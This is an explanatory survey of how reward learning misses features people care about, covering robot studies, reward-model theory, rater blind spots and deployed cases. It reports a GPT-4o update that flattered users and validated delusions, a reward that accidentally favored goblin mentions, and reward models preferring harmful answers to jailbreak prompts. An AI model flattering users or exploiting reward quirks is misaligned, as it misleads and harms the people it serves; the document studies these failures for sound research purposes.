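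The researchers compared this method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks with one missing feature each, feature traces gave a more accurate reward, regardless of the amount of data. They then asked 12 people to teach three features in a simulator, with ten traces per feature. These features were much closer in quality to expert-taught features than to untrained ones. Rewards built on them were still more accurate than those from the comparison method, even though that method had expert demonstrations on a real robot.

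The robot detects that a feature is missing, but the person has to know which one. Bobu and colleagues told their participants which feature to teach, and nearly all of them were men with a technical background. The study therefore did not test whether someone who pushes the arm away because she feels uneasy can work out which feature she cares about. The researchers also expect people to have trouble teaching abstract features such as comfort. If the robot already has a similar feature, as it did with the laptop, β may stay high and the robot will never ask.

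The method also needs data from which the network can calculate the feature. The arm's raw data included the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, which determine the arm's distance from the laptop. A reading app that stored the full text of its articles could learn to judge tone in a similar way, by asking the user to rank a few articles from calmest to angriest. If it had stored only topic scores, her ranking would not help it judge the tone of a new article.

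A longer version of this work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), adds a set-up in which the person teaches the robot each feature separately before it learns how to combine them. In this set-up the robot does not detect missing features, so the person has to think of every relevant feature herself.

The 2023 paper *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, by Bobu, Peng and colleagues, treats matching the robot's features to the person's as a separate goal from learning the task. Checking the match directly requires knowing the person's features. Researchers know these in an experiment because they choose them, but the designer of a household robot usually does not.

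### Asking about a neglected feature

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the person has taught it badly. Merker and colleagues address this case with targeted questions. The robot first uses the demonstrations to sort its features into those that the person controlled well, those that she neglected and those that are irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it has learned about the first group, discards what it has learned about the second, and assumes weights close to zero for features that a language model judges likely to be irrelevant. The robot is then most uncertain about the neglected features, so the standard rule for choosing informative questions selects questions about them.

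The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about, so that she pays attention to it when she answers. In a study with 12 participants, both the new starting beliefs and the explanations made the learned reward significantly more accurate after ten questions, and each worked better alongside the other. Participants found the questions easier to answer with an explanation, but they did not clearly prefer having one. One said they liked balancing the features themselves.

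In simulation, the new starting beliefs improved performance by an average of 13% after five questions. Explanations helped at first, but when the user had neglected only one feature, performance peaked early and then declined with further questions. If the user thinks only about the distance between the cup and a person, her answers do not show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright.

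With this method, the robot must identify which feature the person neglected, and someone else must ensure that the feature is on the list. In the simulations, the robot sometimes classified a well-taught feature as neglected and discarded correct information, so it needed several questions to recover. The user study did not test how well the robot classifies features, because the researchers gave it the correct classification.

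The results also qualify the advice to include more features. Surplus features do no lasting harm in Milli and colleagues' simulations, but here they slowed learning when the robot could ask only a few questions. A version of the method that only pushed the weights of irrelevant features towards zero still beat the standard approach. Reducing these weights makes a long list of features more practical, but it depends on the language model to judge correctly which features are irrelevant. If a user cares about a feature that most people do not, the robot may start with a weight near zero for it. When the robot then asks her to concentrate on a different feature, it assumes that her answers carry no information about the one with the near-zero weight.

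## Reward models for language models

In the robot studies, a feature was missing because the researchers had removed it from a short list. A reward model for a language model usually has no such list. It is a large neural network that receives the whole prompt and answer, and in training it forms whatever internal features help it predict which of two answers people prefer. One might therefore object that it omits nothing. If the reading app gave such a network the full text of every article, the network could learn to use calmness even if nobody had thought of it.

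The objection is largely right for properties of the text, such as tone, length, politeness and layout, because the network can work them out from the text alone. The network may still fail to learn one of these properties, as the itch-scratching robot did, or the property may never vary in the data, but better data can fix both problems.

Learned features can cover tastes that differ between people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train a network to produce features shared by all raters, and score each answer by a weighted sum of those features, with different weights for each rater. For a new user, they keep the features and fit only the weights from a few of that user's choices. Nobody has to name the features, which helps because people often can't fully explain why they prefer an answer.

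This method needs an ID for each rater, which the usual training data lack. It also needs many raters. Barreto and colleagues bound the difference between a model's loss on its training data and its loss across the whole population. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1 and a model's average loss has a variance of 0.04 between users. With 100 raters, the 95% confidence bound stays at about 0.07 however many answers each gives. With 10,000 raters, it can fall to about 0.006.

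### What the network does not receive

Making a reward model larger does not supply information missing from its training data. Each record usually contains a prompt, two answers and the rater's choice, but not who the rater was or what situation they were in, such as how much money or time they had. The model can infer some of this from the prompt, since a student who asks about fee waivers is probably not rich, but it then learns the average preference of everyone who might have written the same words.

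The record also leaves out what happened later. A rater who judges career advice within a minute cannot report how it turned out. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after relying too heavily on short-term feedback. Finally, raters can only respond to what they notice. If a programmer approves code with a hidden security flaw, the approval counts in the code's favor, even though the code may contain enough information to reveal the flaw.

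Some developers instead score answers with a written rubric, a list of criteria that another language model checks one by one. The score then depends on a short list of features again. Suppose a rubric for college advice gives points for accuracy, completeness and clarity. An answer that steers a poor student towards expensive loans can get full marks because no criterion covers what the student can afford. Training on the rubric score can make the advice worse if affordability competes with the listed criteria for space in the answer, as attributes compete for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A catch-all criterion such as "overall helpfulness" leaves the judgment to the grading model, which also has no information about the student's finances. But a rubric is much easier to inspect than the features inside a neural network, since anyone can read it and notice that affordability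 is missing.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. This can be the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received, the day of the week or random error. They write the value of answer a in hidden context z as u(a, z). The chance that a beats answer b in the data is the share of contexts in which u(a, z) is larger than u(b, z), with ties counting half.

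In one example, a company's chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This benefits the majority slightly, but students who depend on the grant lose a lot.

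We can put numbers on this. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes, and the company compares answers on three subjects:

| Subject of the answer | Value to high-income students | Value to low-income students | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant | 0 | 20 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Merit scholarships | 1 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Application essays | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The *Borda count* of an answer is its average chance of winning against an answer chosen at random from the list, counting a comparison with itself as one half. It is equivalent to a well-known voting rule. Essays beat each of the other two subjects 80% of the time, so their Borda count is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5)/3 = 0.7.

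Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts. They assume unlimited data, in which every pair is equally common, and a model that can give each answer any score. Let p(a, c) be the share of choices that favor a over c, let û(a) be the learned score and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Training looks for the scores that make the choices most probable, with a small penalty of strength λ on large scores. At the best scores, the derivative for each answer a is zero, which gives

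λ·û(a) + Σ σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ p(a, c)

where both sums run over the other answers c. Now add one half to each side. On the left this is the missing term for c = a, since σ(0) = ½, and on the right it is the draw against itself. The right side is then the number of answers times the Borda count of a. The left side is F(û(a)), where

F(x) = λx + Σ σ(x − û(c))

and the sum now includes every answer. F is the same function for all answers and it always increases, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

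In the table, the Borda count reverses the ranking by average value. Without the penalty, the learned scores are about 0.97 for essays, 0 for scholarships and −0.97 for the grant. A chatbot that maximised this score would write about essays and never mention the grant, which is worth the most on average.

### When the learned ranking can be trusted

The two rankings agree if hidden context acts like ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for cases where each answer's value varies around its average independently of the others and with the same distribution, given a mild condition on that distribution's shape. The Pell Grant breaks this assumption because income affects its value far more than it affects the value of essay advice.

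The better answer can have a lower Borda count than a worse one even when a majority of raters prefers it in every pair. Suppose 51% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. B has a higher Borda count than A, 0.63 against 0.54, because its majority over C is so large. This can happen even if A has the highest average value. Without C in the data, A would have the higher Borda count.

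The learned ranking can therefore depend on which answers the developer compares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* examines this with 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using the replies of different political groups to estimate how much each group values each option. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the appearances from some options to others was enough to change the ranking.

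In an example from the same paper, the ranking favors an answer that few people care about. One third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average value, but they get the highest score because they win about 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the other two.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, explain why strong preferences have so little influence. They consider a weighted-sum model in which the differences between answers are normally distributed. The learned weights then point in the same direction as an average of people's own weights, with each person counted in proportion to the variance of their choices. Someone who splits 60–40 on a typical pair counts about 24 times as much as someone who splits 99–1, although the second person's preference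 is about 11 times as strong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that a rule favoring the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, even though it would help in the college example. They also point out that the Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Raters who want A to win and see B as its main rival can vote against B even when it is paired with an option they like less.

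### Learning a spread of scores

To find out where hidden context matters, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ(a) and variance s(a)², and the model is trained on the formula

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

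An answer whose value depends heavily on hidden context will tend to beat weak answers less reliably, and lose to strong ones less reliably, than its average would suggest. A large variance accounts for this pattern. A second, categorical version spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores. In both, the share of variation that the text explains is

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers)

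For example, r² is 0.75 if the means have a variance of 3 and the average answer has a variance of 1.

In 2023 the researchers tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the more harmless answer in the other half. In the combined data, the rater's instructions are hidden context. With the normal version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together. With the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

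The researchers also collected pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to the safe one. A second test measured how often each model agreed with raters about which of two answers to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
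|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal version, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal version, by 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical version, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical version, by 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not by itself reduce the first error, and if anything increased it. The improvement came from scoring each answer by a low quantile, which penalises answers with widely spread scores. For example, if a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, their 1% quantiles are about −1.5 and −0.2, so the refusal scores higher. The researchers tested the reward models but did not train chatbots on them.

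A low quantile is a sensible choice when the disagreement is about harm. In the college example, though, it would favor scholarships even if the model had learned the true distributions, because the worst case is 1 for scholarships and 0 for the other two subjects. The company would still not recommend the grant, which is worth more than twice as much on average.

A low r² also has several possible causes. Random error counts as hidden context, so a low r² can reflect either a careless rater or a missing feature. r² would be 0.5 both for user A, who cares only about topics, and for user B, who also cares about tone. All of user A's unexplained variance would be noise, while three quarters of user B's would come from tone. r² is also hard to interpret without a comparison. The value 0.53 came from the mixed data in one version and from purely harmlessness data in the other. The researchers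 could attribute the drop to conflicting instructions because they knew which half of the data each pair belonged to. A developer who did not know this might see only a moderately low r².

### When one score per answer fits the data

A more direct check is whether any set of scores can reproduce the choices. In a Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply, so if essays beat scholarships by 4 to 1 and scholarships beat the grant by 4 to 1, essays should beat the grant by 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. In the college example, essays beat the grant only 80% of the time, so no set of scores can fit all three pairs. The learned scores predict 73% for each of the first two pairs and 87% for the third, while the true figure is 80% for all three.

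In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that a Bradley-Terry model can fit preferences exactly if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing answers are independent draws from two distributions. An answer's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. Conversely, any preferences that the model fits exactly could have come from such a process. Datasets in which someone makes the better answer by editing the worse one strongly violate independence, and Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model may be misspecified.

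If a Bradley-Terry model cannot match the data, training converges to the best-fit parameter, weighting each pair by how often it appears. To test this, the researchers built two artificial datasets with the same best-fit scores, but the model could match only one of them. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to their target for both datasets. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the dataset the model could match and 6.6 for the other.

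They also measure how well the training comparisons cover the test comparisons, which they call *connectivity*. It is low when two reward models can nearly agree on every training pair but differ substantially on the test answers. They trained simple reward models on a language model's internal features, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested them on general instruction-following questions. Two datasets that emphasise safety had the lowest connectivity to the test questions and gave accuracies of 74% and 75%. The dataset with the highest connectivity gave 78%. Training data of the same kind as the test gave 82%, with lower connectivity but larger differences between scores.

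This measure can show a developer that a feature the network could use barely varies in the data. It covers only differences between reward models that the network can express, so it does not account for a rater's income. Good fit also doesn't guarantee that a model includes every feature that matters to the user, since a model that uses only topic match fits user B's choices perfectly.

### Estimators for users who differ

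Anonymous single choices do not determine the average value of an answer across users, so any method that aims for the average has to add an assumption or collect more data. Aouad and colleagues add an assumption. They suppose that tastes are symmetric about the average, so that for any two answers, a user is as likely to lean further than average towards the first as towards the second by the same amount. Let t be the average difference in value between the answers and e a user's deviation from it. The first answer then wins with probability

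E[σ(t + e)]

which rises with t and equals one half at t = 0. So the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average value.

The *sign estimator* looks for scores that agree with as many individual choices as possible, instead of scores that make the choices most probable. With enough data, it ranks answers by average value. For weighted-sum models, the error in the direction of the weights shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of choices, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error bound takes about eight times as much data. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard in general, so the practical version uses a smooth approximation.

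Researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over another, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum to each person's estimated preferences. With 200,000 choices, the angle between the learned weights and the true average was 63° for the standard method and 41° for the sign estimator. Disagreement with the true average preference fell from about 13% to just under 8%. The simulated tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the sign estimator tolerates some violation of its symmetry assumption. It also beat a method that used rater IDs to sort people into two, three or five groups.

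The college example is far from symmetric, because many students care slightly and a few care a lot. Most students prefer essays to scholarships and scholarships to the grant, so the sign estimator would learn the same reversed ranking as the standard method.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* instead uses extra information about raters. The smallest useful addition is a link between two choices by the same person. If m is the average difference in value between two answers and V is its variance across users, the chance that the second answer wins is approximately

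σ(m) + ½·σ″(m)·V

The second derivative σ″ is negative when m is positive, so disagreement pulls the win rate towards 50%. A standard model ignores this effect and attributes the lower win rate to a small m. The linked choices make it possible to estimate V, even if they concern different questions, because a network trained on them can predict how likely one person is to give any particular pair of replies. The corrected method is still an approximation.

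With a reply from every type of user on every pair, the average can be recovered exactly. Suppose the users follow Bradley-Terry models, and keep only the pairs on which all types agree. The odds that they agree on the second answer rather than the first are the product of the individual odds:

exp(d₁) × exp(d₂) × … = exp(d₁ + d₂ + …)

where dᵢ is the difference in value for type i. The sum in the exponent is the average difference times the number of types. But this throws away every disagreement, and the paper proves that with more than three types, any consistent method of a broad class that trains the language model directly on preferences must do the same. If users are nearly indifferent, three types agree about 25% of the time and ten types only 0.2%.

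The researchers tried the method on an eight-billion-parameter language model, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The learned reward agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6%. For a language model trained directly, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. They resampled the simulated replies until all three types agreed, so these figures do not reflect how much data they discarded. The researchers suggest that developers who can identify the types could waste less data by training a reward model for each one and averaging them.

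### How many answers each user must give

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out how many times a developer has to ask the same person the same question to rank chatbots by their average value across users and tasks. Users can differ in any way, and the developer asks each sampled user to compare two chatbots d times on one task.

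An example from Aouad and colleagues shows why one answer per user is not enough to tell which chatbot is better on average. Suppose 70% of users prefer chatbot A by 1 unit and 30% prefer chatbot B by 5 units. A is worse by 0.8 units on average, but wins about 51% of single comparisons. A would win just as often if everyone preferred it by 0.055 units. A second answer from each user distinguishes these two populations, because the same user picks A twice 37% of the time in the first and 26% in the second. But other pairs of populations with opposite average rankings match on two answers per user and differ only on the third, others match on three and differ only on the fourth, and so on.

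If Δ is the smallest gap in average value between any two chatbots, the number of repeats has to grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that this many is also enough. Let p be the chance that a particular user picks A. With β = 1, the user's difference in value is

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ] / k

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Here pᵏ is the chance that the user picks A k times in a row, so d answers are enough to estimate the first d terms without bias. The remaining terms shrink exponentially as d grows. The obvious method, which estimates each user's difference separately, forces it into the allowed range and averages the results, needs a number of repeats that grows as 1/Δ².

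When values run from 0 to 1 and β is 1, the bound guarantees a small enough bias with 18 answers for a gap Δ of 0.01, and with 24 for a gap of 0.001. The number of answers required is much more sensitive to β. At β = 5, where users almost always pick an option that is better by the full unit, the bound requires about 640 answers for a gap of 0.01. The number of users the developer needs grows roughly as 1/Δ².

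One of their algorithms usually needs fewer answers from each user. It draws a random, mostly small number of answers per user and gives more weight to the rare long sequences. The maximum number of answers still grows with log(1/Δ), but the average does not. In simulations with gaps between 0.06 and 0.002, the algorithm averaged between 1 and 2.24 answers per user and task. On populations built from real votes on the chatbot-ranking site LM Arena, the obvious method needed many more repeats when the researchers changed the mix of tasks to make the problem hard, while the other three algorithms were hardly affected.

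Real data seldom contain many answers from the same rater. An early LM Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. By contrast with Aiyer and Shao, Barreto and colleagues have a bound that is smallest when every answer comes from a different rater. But they want to predict the choices of new users, while Aiyer and Shao want to estimate the average strength of preference.

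The guarantee also assumes that β is known and the same for everyone, and that a person's repeated answers are independent, which fails if people remember what they said. The method measures how strongly people care by how consistently they choose, so a tired user who chooses inconsistently counts as nearly indifferent. It still does not reveal which feature makes users disagree.

### Raters who overlook something

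Asking a rater many times does not help if the rater makes the same mistake each time. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to model what raters believe about the behaviour they are judging. In their theory, a rater values behaviour by a weighted sum of features, but the feedback depends on how much of each feature the rater believes is present:

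true value = Σ weight × actual amount
feedback = Σ weight × believed amount

They assume that the system knows both amounts and has to infer the weights. In one example, a rater judges pieces of code by security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece is valid but has a flaw that the rater misses, and the rater sees no flaw in the other pieces either. The rater therefore believes that the amount of "flaw" is zero in every piece, so any weight on flaws gives the same feedback, and the system might conclude that flaws are good.

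One more piece of code, with a flaw that the rater notices, removes the ambiguity. Suppose validity is worth 1 and a flaw −10. The rater gives −9 to the code with the visible flaw and +1 to the code with the hidden one. A system that knows which flaw the rater missed infers the correct weight of −10 for a flaw, and therefore that the code with the hidden flaw is also worth −9. A system that treats both ratings as accurate has two pieces of code with the same features but different ratings. Its least-squares estimate of the flaw's weight is −5, half the true value.

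A rater's feedback leaves some values undetermined if two sets of weights imply the same feedback on everything the rater judged but assign different values to some possible behaviour. Lang and Forré prove that this cannot happen if every possible behaviour's actual features are a weighted combination of the features the rater believed were present in the examples.

The proposal does not require anyone to know a rater's concepts exactly. The system can use a richer set of features, provided that one linear translation turns both the actual and the believed amounts of those features into the rater's. A richer set leaves at least as much undetermined, and the guarantee holds only if the rater's feedback settles whatever remains. The proposed features are the internal features of large language models, which researchers have had some success in translating linearly into concepts that people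 understand. This part of the work includes no experiments, and it requires the system to represent what the rater failed to notice as well as what the rater cares about.

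## Evidence from farmers, firms and deployed systems

In most of the studies so far, researchers knew which feature was missing because they had removed it themselves. Outside such studies, someone first has to discover that anything is missing. In the cases below, someone usually discovered this by looking at information that the learner ignored or never collected.

### Seaweed farmers and the size of their pods

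Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, studied seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia. Farmers there cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie them to lines in shallow water and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. The average farmer had done this for 18 years, long enough for well over a hundred harvests.

The researchers expected experience to help only with the things a farmer keeps track of. In their model, as with attentionally stable errors, a farmer who doubts that pod size matters never sees the evidence that it does. The loss can be arbitrarily large even if keeping track would take very little effort. The model also predicts that farmers will make mistakes only in aspects of their work that they cannot describe, and a survey can check this prediction.

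In a survey of 489 farmers, 86% could not say how big their pods were, and 87% would not guess the best size. Only 1% or 2% failed to answer the same questions about the distance between lines. Because the farmers paid no attention to pod size, it varied a lot even within one plot. Each harvest could therefore have shown which sizes did best, but nobody recorded the results.

The researchers then ran trials with 117 of the farmers, using about 300 pods each. For 65 farmers, they sorted the pods the farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each group on separate lines. For the other 52, they planted pods in a wider range of set weights and also compared two distances between pods.

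In the first group, the median predicted gain in income was 7% for switching from a farmer's average pod size to the best of the three sizes, and 23% for switching from the worst to the best. In the second group, the median gain over the farmer's usual average was 38%. The best size differed between farmers, so a general rule such as "use bigger pods" would have been wrong for some of them. Farmers did keep track of the distance between pods. A distance of 15 cm was the better choice for 80% of them, and most already used it.

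The researchers calculated these gains from the trial harvests rather than measuring income afterwards. They assumed that prices and other farming methods would stay the same, although prices might fall if everyone grew more.

The farmers had helped to plant, weigh and harvest the trial pods, so they had seen all the raw data. In the next growing cycle, their pod sizes did not change significantly relative to a control group's. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of the returns from different pod sizes on his own plot, with the best one highlighted, and talked him through it. About two months later, the farmers' pods were 7 grams heavier relative to the control group's, compared with an average weight of 106 grams at the start. The effect after the table differed clearly from the effect before it (p = 0.003), but the 7-gram increase was only borderline significant on its own.

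Two details weaken the conclusion that the summary caused the change. Farmers whose tables recommended larger pods seem to have begun using them before they received the tables. The table also came with a recommendation and a conversation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the advice. Advice alone might not have had much effect, though, since only about 10% of farmers said they would change their methods because a friend, the government or a non-governmental organisation recommended it, while about 40% said they would because of results on other plots.

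The outside information in this case was little more than a question from someone who suspected that pod size mattered. That person also weighed the pods and sorted the harvest by size.

### A bagel seller's prices

Businesses can overlook patterns in their own sales in the same way. The economist Steven Levitt studied a family bagel business in 2016, found that the owner was setting the wrong prices, and attributed this to a lack of feedback. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues point out that Levitt found the mistake in the same data the owner had, which suggests that the problem was inattention rather than a lack of feedback.

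They also explain why the owner would be more likely to notice a mistake about quantity than one about price. Suppose he charges $1 and expects to sell 100 bagels a day, but sells only 80. He will notice that his takings are $20 short every day. Now suppose he is right that he will sell 100 at $1, but thinks he would sell only 60 at $1.50 when he would really sell 90. The higher price would bring in $135 a day instead of $100, but his takings at $1 match his forecast. If he has changed his prices before, he could find the mistake in his records, but like the patient with the cold medicine, he sees no reason to check.

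Larger firms make lasting mistakes too. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues cite studies of companies that ignore predictable patterns in demand when setting prices, and of companies that keep losing money on search advertising for well-known brands.

### Why engagement can mislead a platform

Online platforms keep detailed records, but mostly of what users do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what a platform can learn from these records if people often act against their considered wishes. In their model, the platform aims to make users better off but observes only engagement, such as how long people stay.

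Suppose the reading app's user opens it for one article, which is worth 3 to her. After each article, she has a probability p of reading another on impulse. Each extra article is worth −1 to her because of the time it takes. She reads p/(1 − p) extra articles on average, so the average value of the visit is 3 − p/(1 − p).

| Chance of reading another | Articles per visit | Value of the visit to her |
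|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 67% | 3 | 1 |
| 75% | 4 | 0 |
| 80% | 5 | −1 |

When an app makes its articles harder to put down, a user's engagement doubles from two articles to four, but the visit loses all its value to her. If the app goes one step further in the same direction, the average visit leaves her worse off, so she deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues derive the same pattern in their own model, in which changes to a platform steadily raise engagement until users suddenly quit "cold turkey".

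More engagement can also mean that the user is better off. Suppose the app instead improves its articles, so that she deliberately reads three worth 3 each, and the chance of an impulse after the third stays at 50%. She again reads four articles on average, but the visit is now worth 8. The app cannot determine from the average alone whether a visit is worth 8 or nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues find that, in general, whether engagement and welfare rise together depends on how the content changes.

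### What Twitter users said they wanted

One way to separate the two cases is to ask users. In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US users that February. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked, for each tweet, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

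Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower than the chronological feed's political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political difference is modest. If ratings were normally distributed, users would rate a political tweet from the algorithm above one from the chronological feed about 45% of the time.

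The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24). They left readers angrier, but also a little happier. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm than with a chronological feed, so the algorithm succeeded by the company's usual measure. Like time on the site, an average rating across all tweets would have hidden the problem with political tweets.

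Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's own answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Survey answers are therefore a different proxy objective and may have omissions of their own. People may answer as they think they should, and an answer about one tweet is weak evidence of the effect of a month of similar tweets. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

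Platforms already use some information of this kind. Experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve user retention. But platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so engagement still dominates ranking.

A newer audit of the same platform, now called X, found a wider gap. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 US users in September and October 2024. It compared users' stated values, across 19 basic values such as tradition and caring, with the values that a language model detected in posts. Users' own values had an average rank correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm amplified. The correlation with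 amplified values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, it was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive for Republicans. Users' beliefs about which values the algorithm favored had a small positive correlation with their own values, so most had probably not noticed the mismatch.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats replied slightly more to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X is known to give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum, replies would carry about two thirds of the total weight if every other form of engagement counted as one like.

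On this explanation, the platform has the wrong model of how preferences lead to behaviour, because it treats an angry reply as a sign of interest. The evidence is thin so far, because the analysis covered only 961 engagement events from 149 people and did not test the mechanism experimentally.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI learned from its users that its measurements had a gap. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

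OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's automated evaluations generally looked good before the release. In A/B tests, which compare versions on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to trust the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

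The A/B tests were a weak check because they relied partly on the same kind of reaction that the training had rewarded. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and the tests also counted those ratings, along with side-by-side choices and usage. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that flatters more will do better in both training and the tests. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

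OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company did not measure it when deciding whether to release the update. Similarly, the designers of the four-attribute platform cared about well-being but left it out of the proxy.

The problem surfaced within days of the update reaching everyone. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on the Monday.

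The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and letting some users try new versions early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Sycophancy tests will help catch this problem if it returns, but they will not catch others. Hands-on testing may be more useful for finding those, because a tester can object to a model without knowing which property is missing from the evaluations.

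### Complaints about AI models in 2026

User complaints exposed two more problems that companies described in April 2026, although neither is a clean example of an omitted feature.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins so often. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overly familiar. During the investigation, a safety researcher who had noticed a few of these mentions asked colleagues to check for them, and they found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%.

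Months later, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this reward tended to favor answers with creature words. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The habit also spread to answers without that personality.

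The reward had favored a property that nobody meant to reward, which is a different error from leaving out a property that users value. But as in the seaweed study, the evidence was easy to count once someone suggested what to count.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding tool worse for some users. In one of them, in March, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium because internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, yet most users kept the medium default. A system that inferred preferences only from settings might have inferred that these users were satisfied. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change in April.

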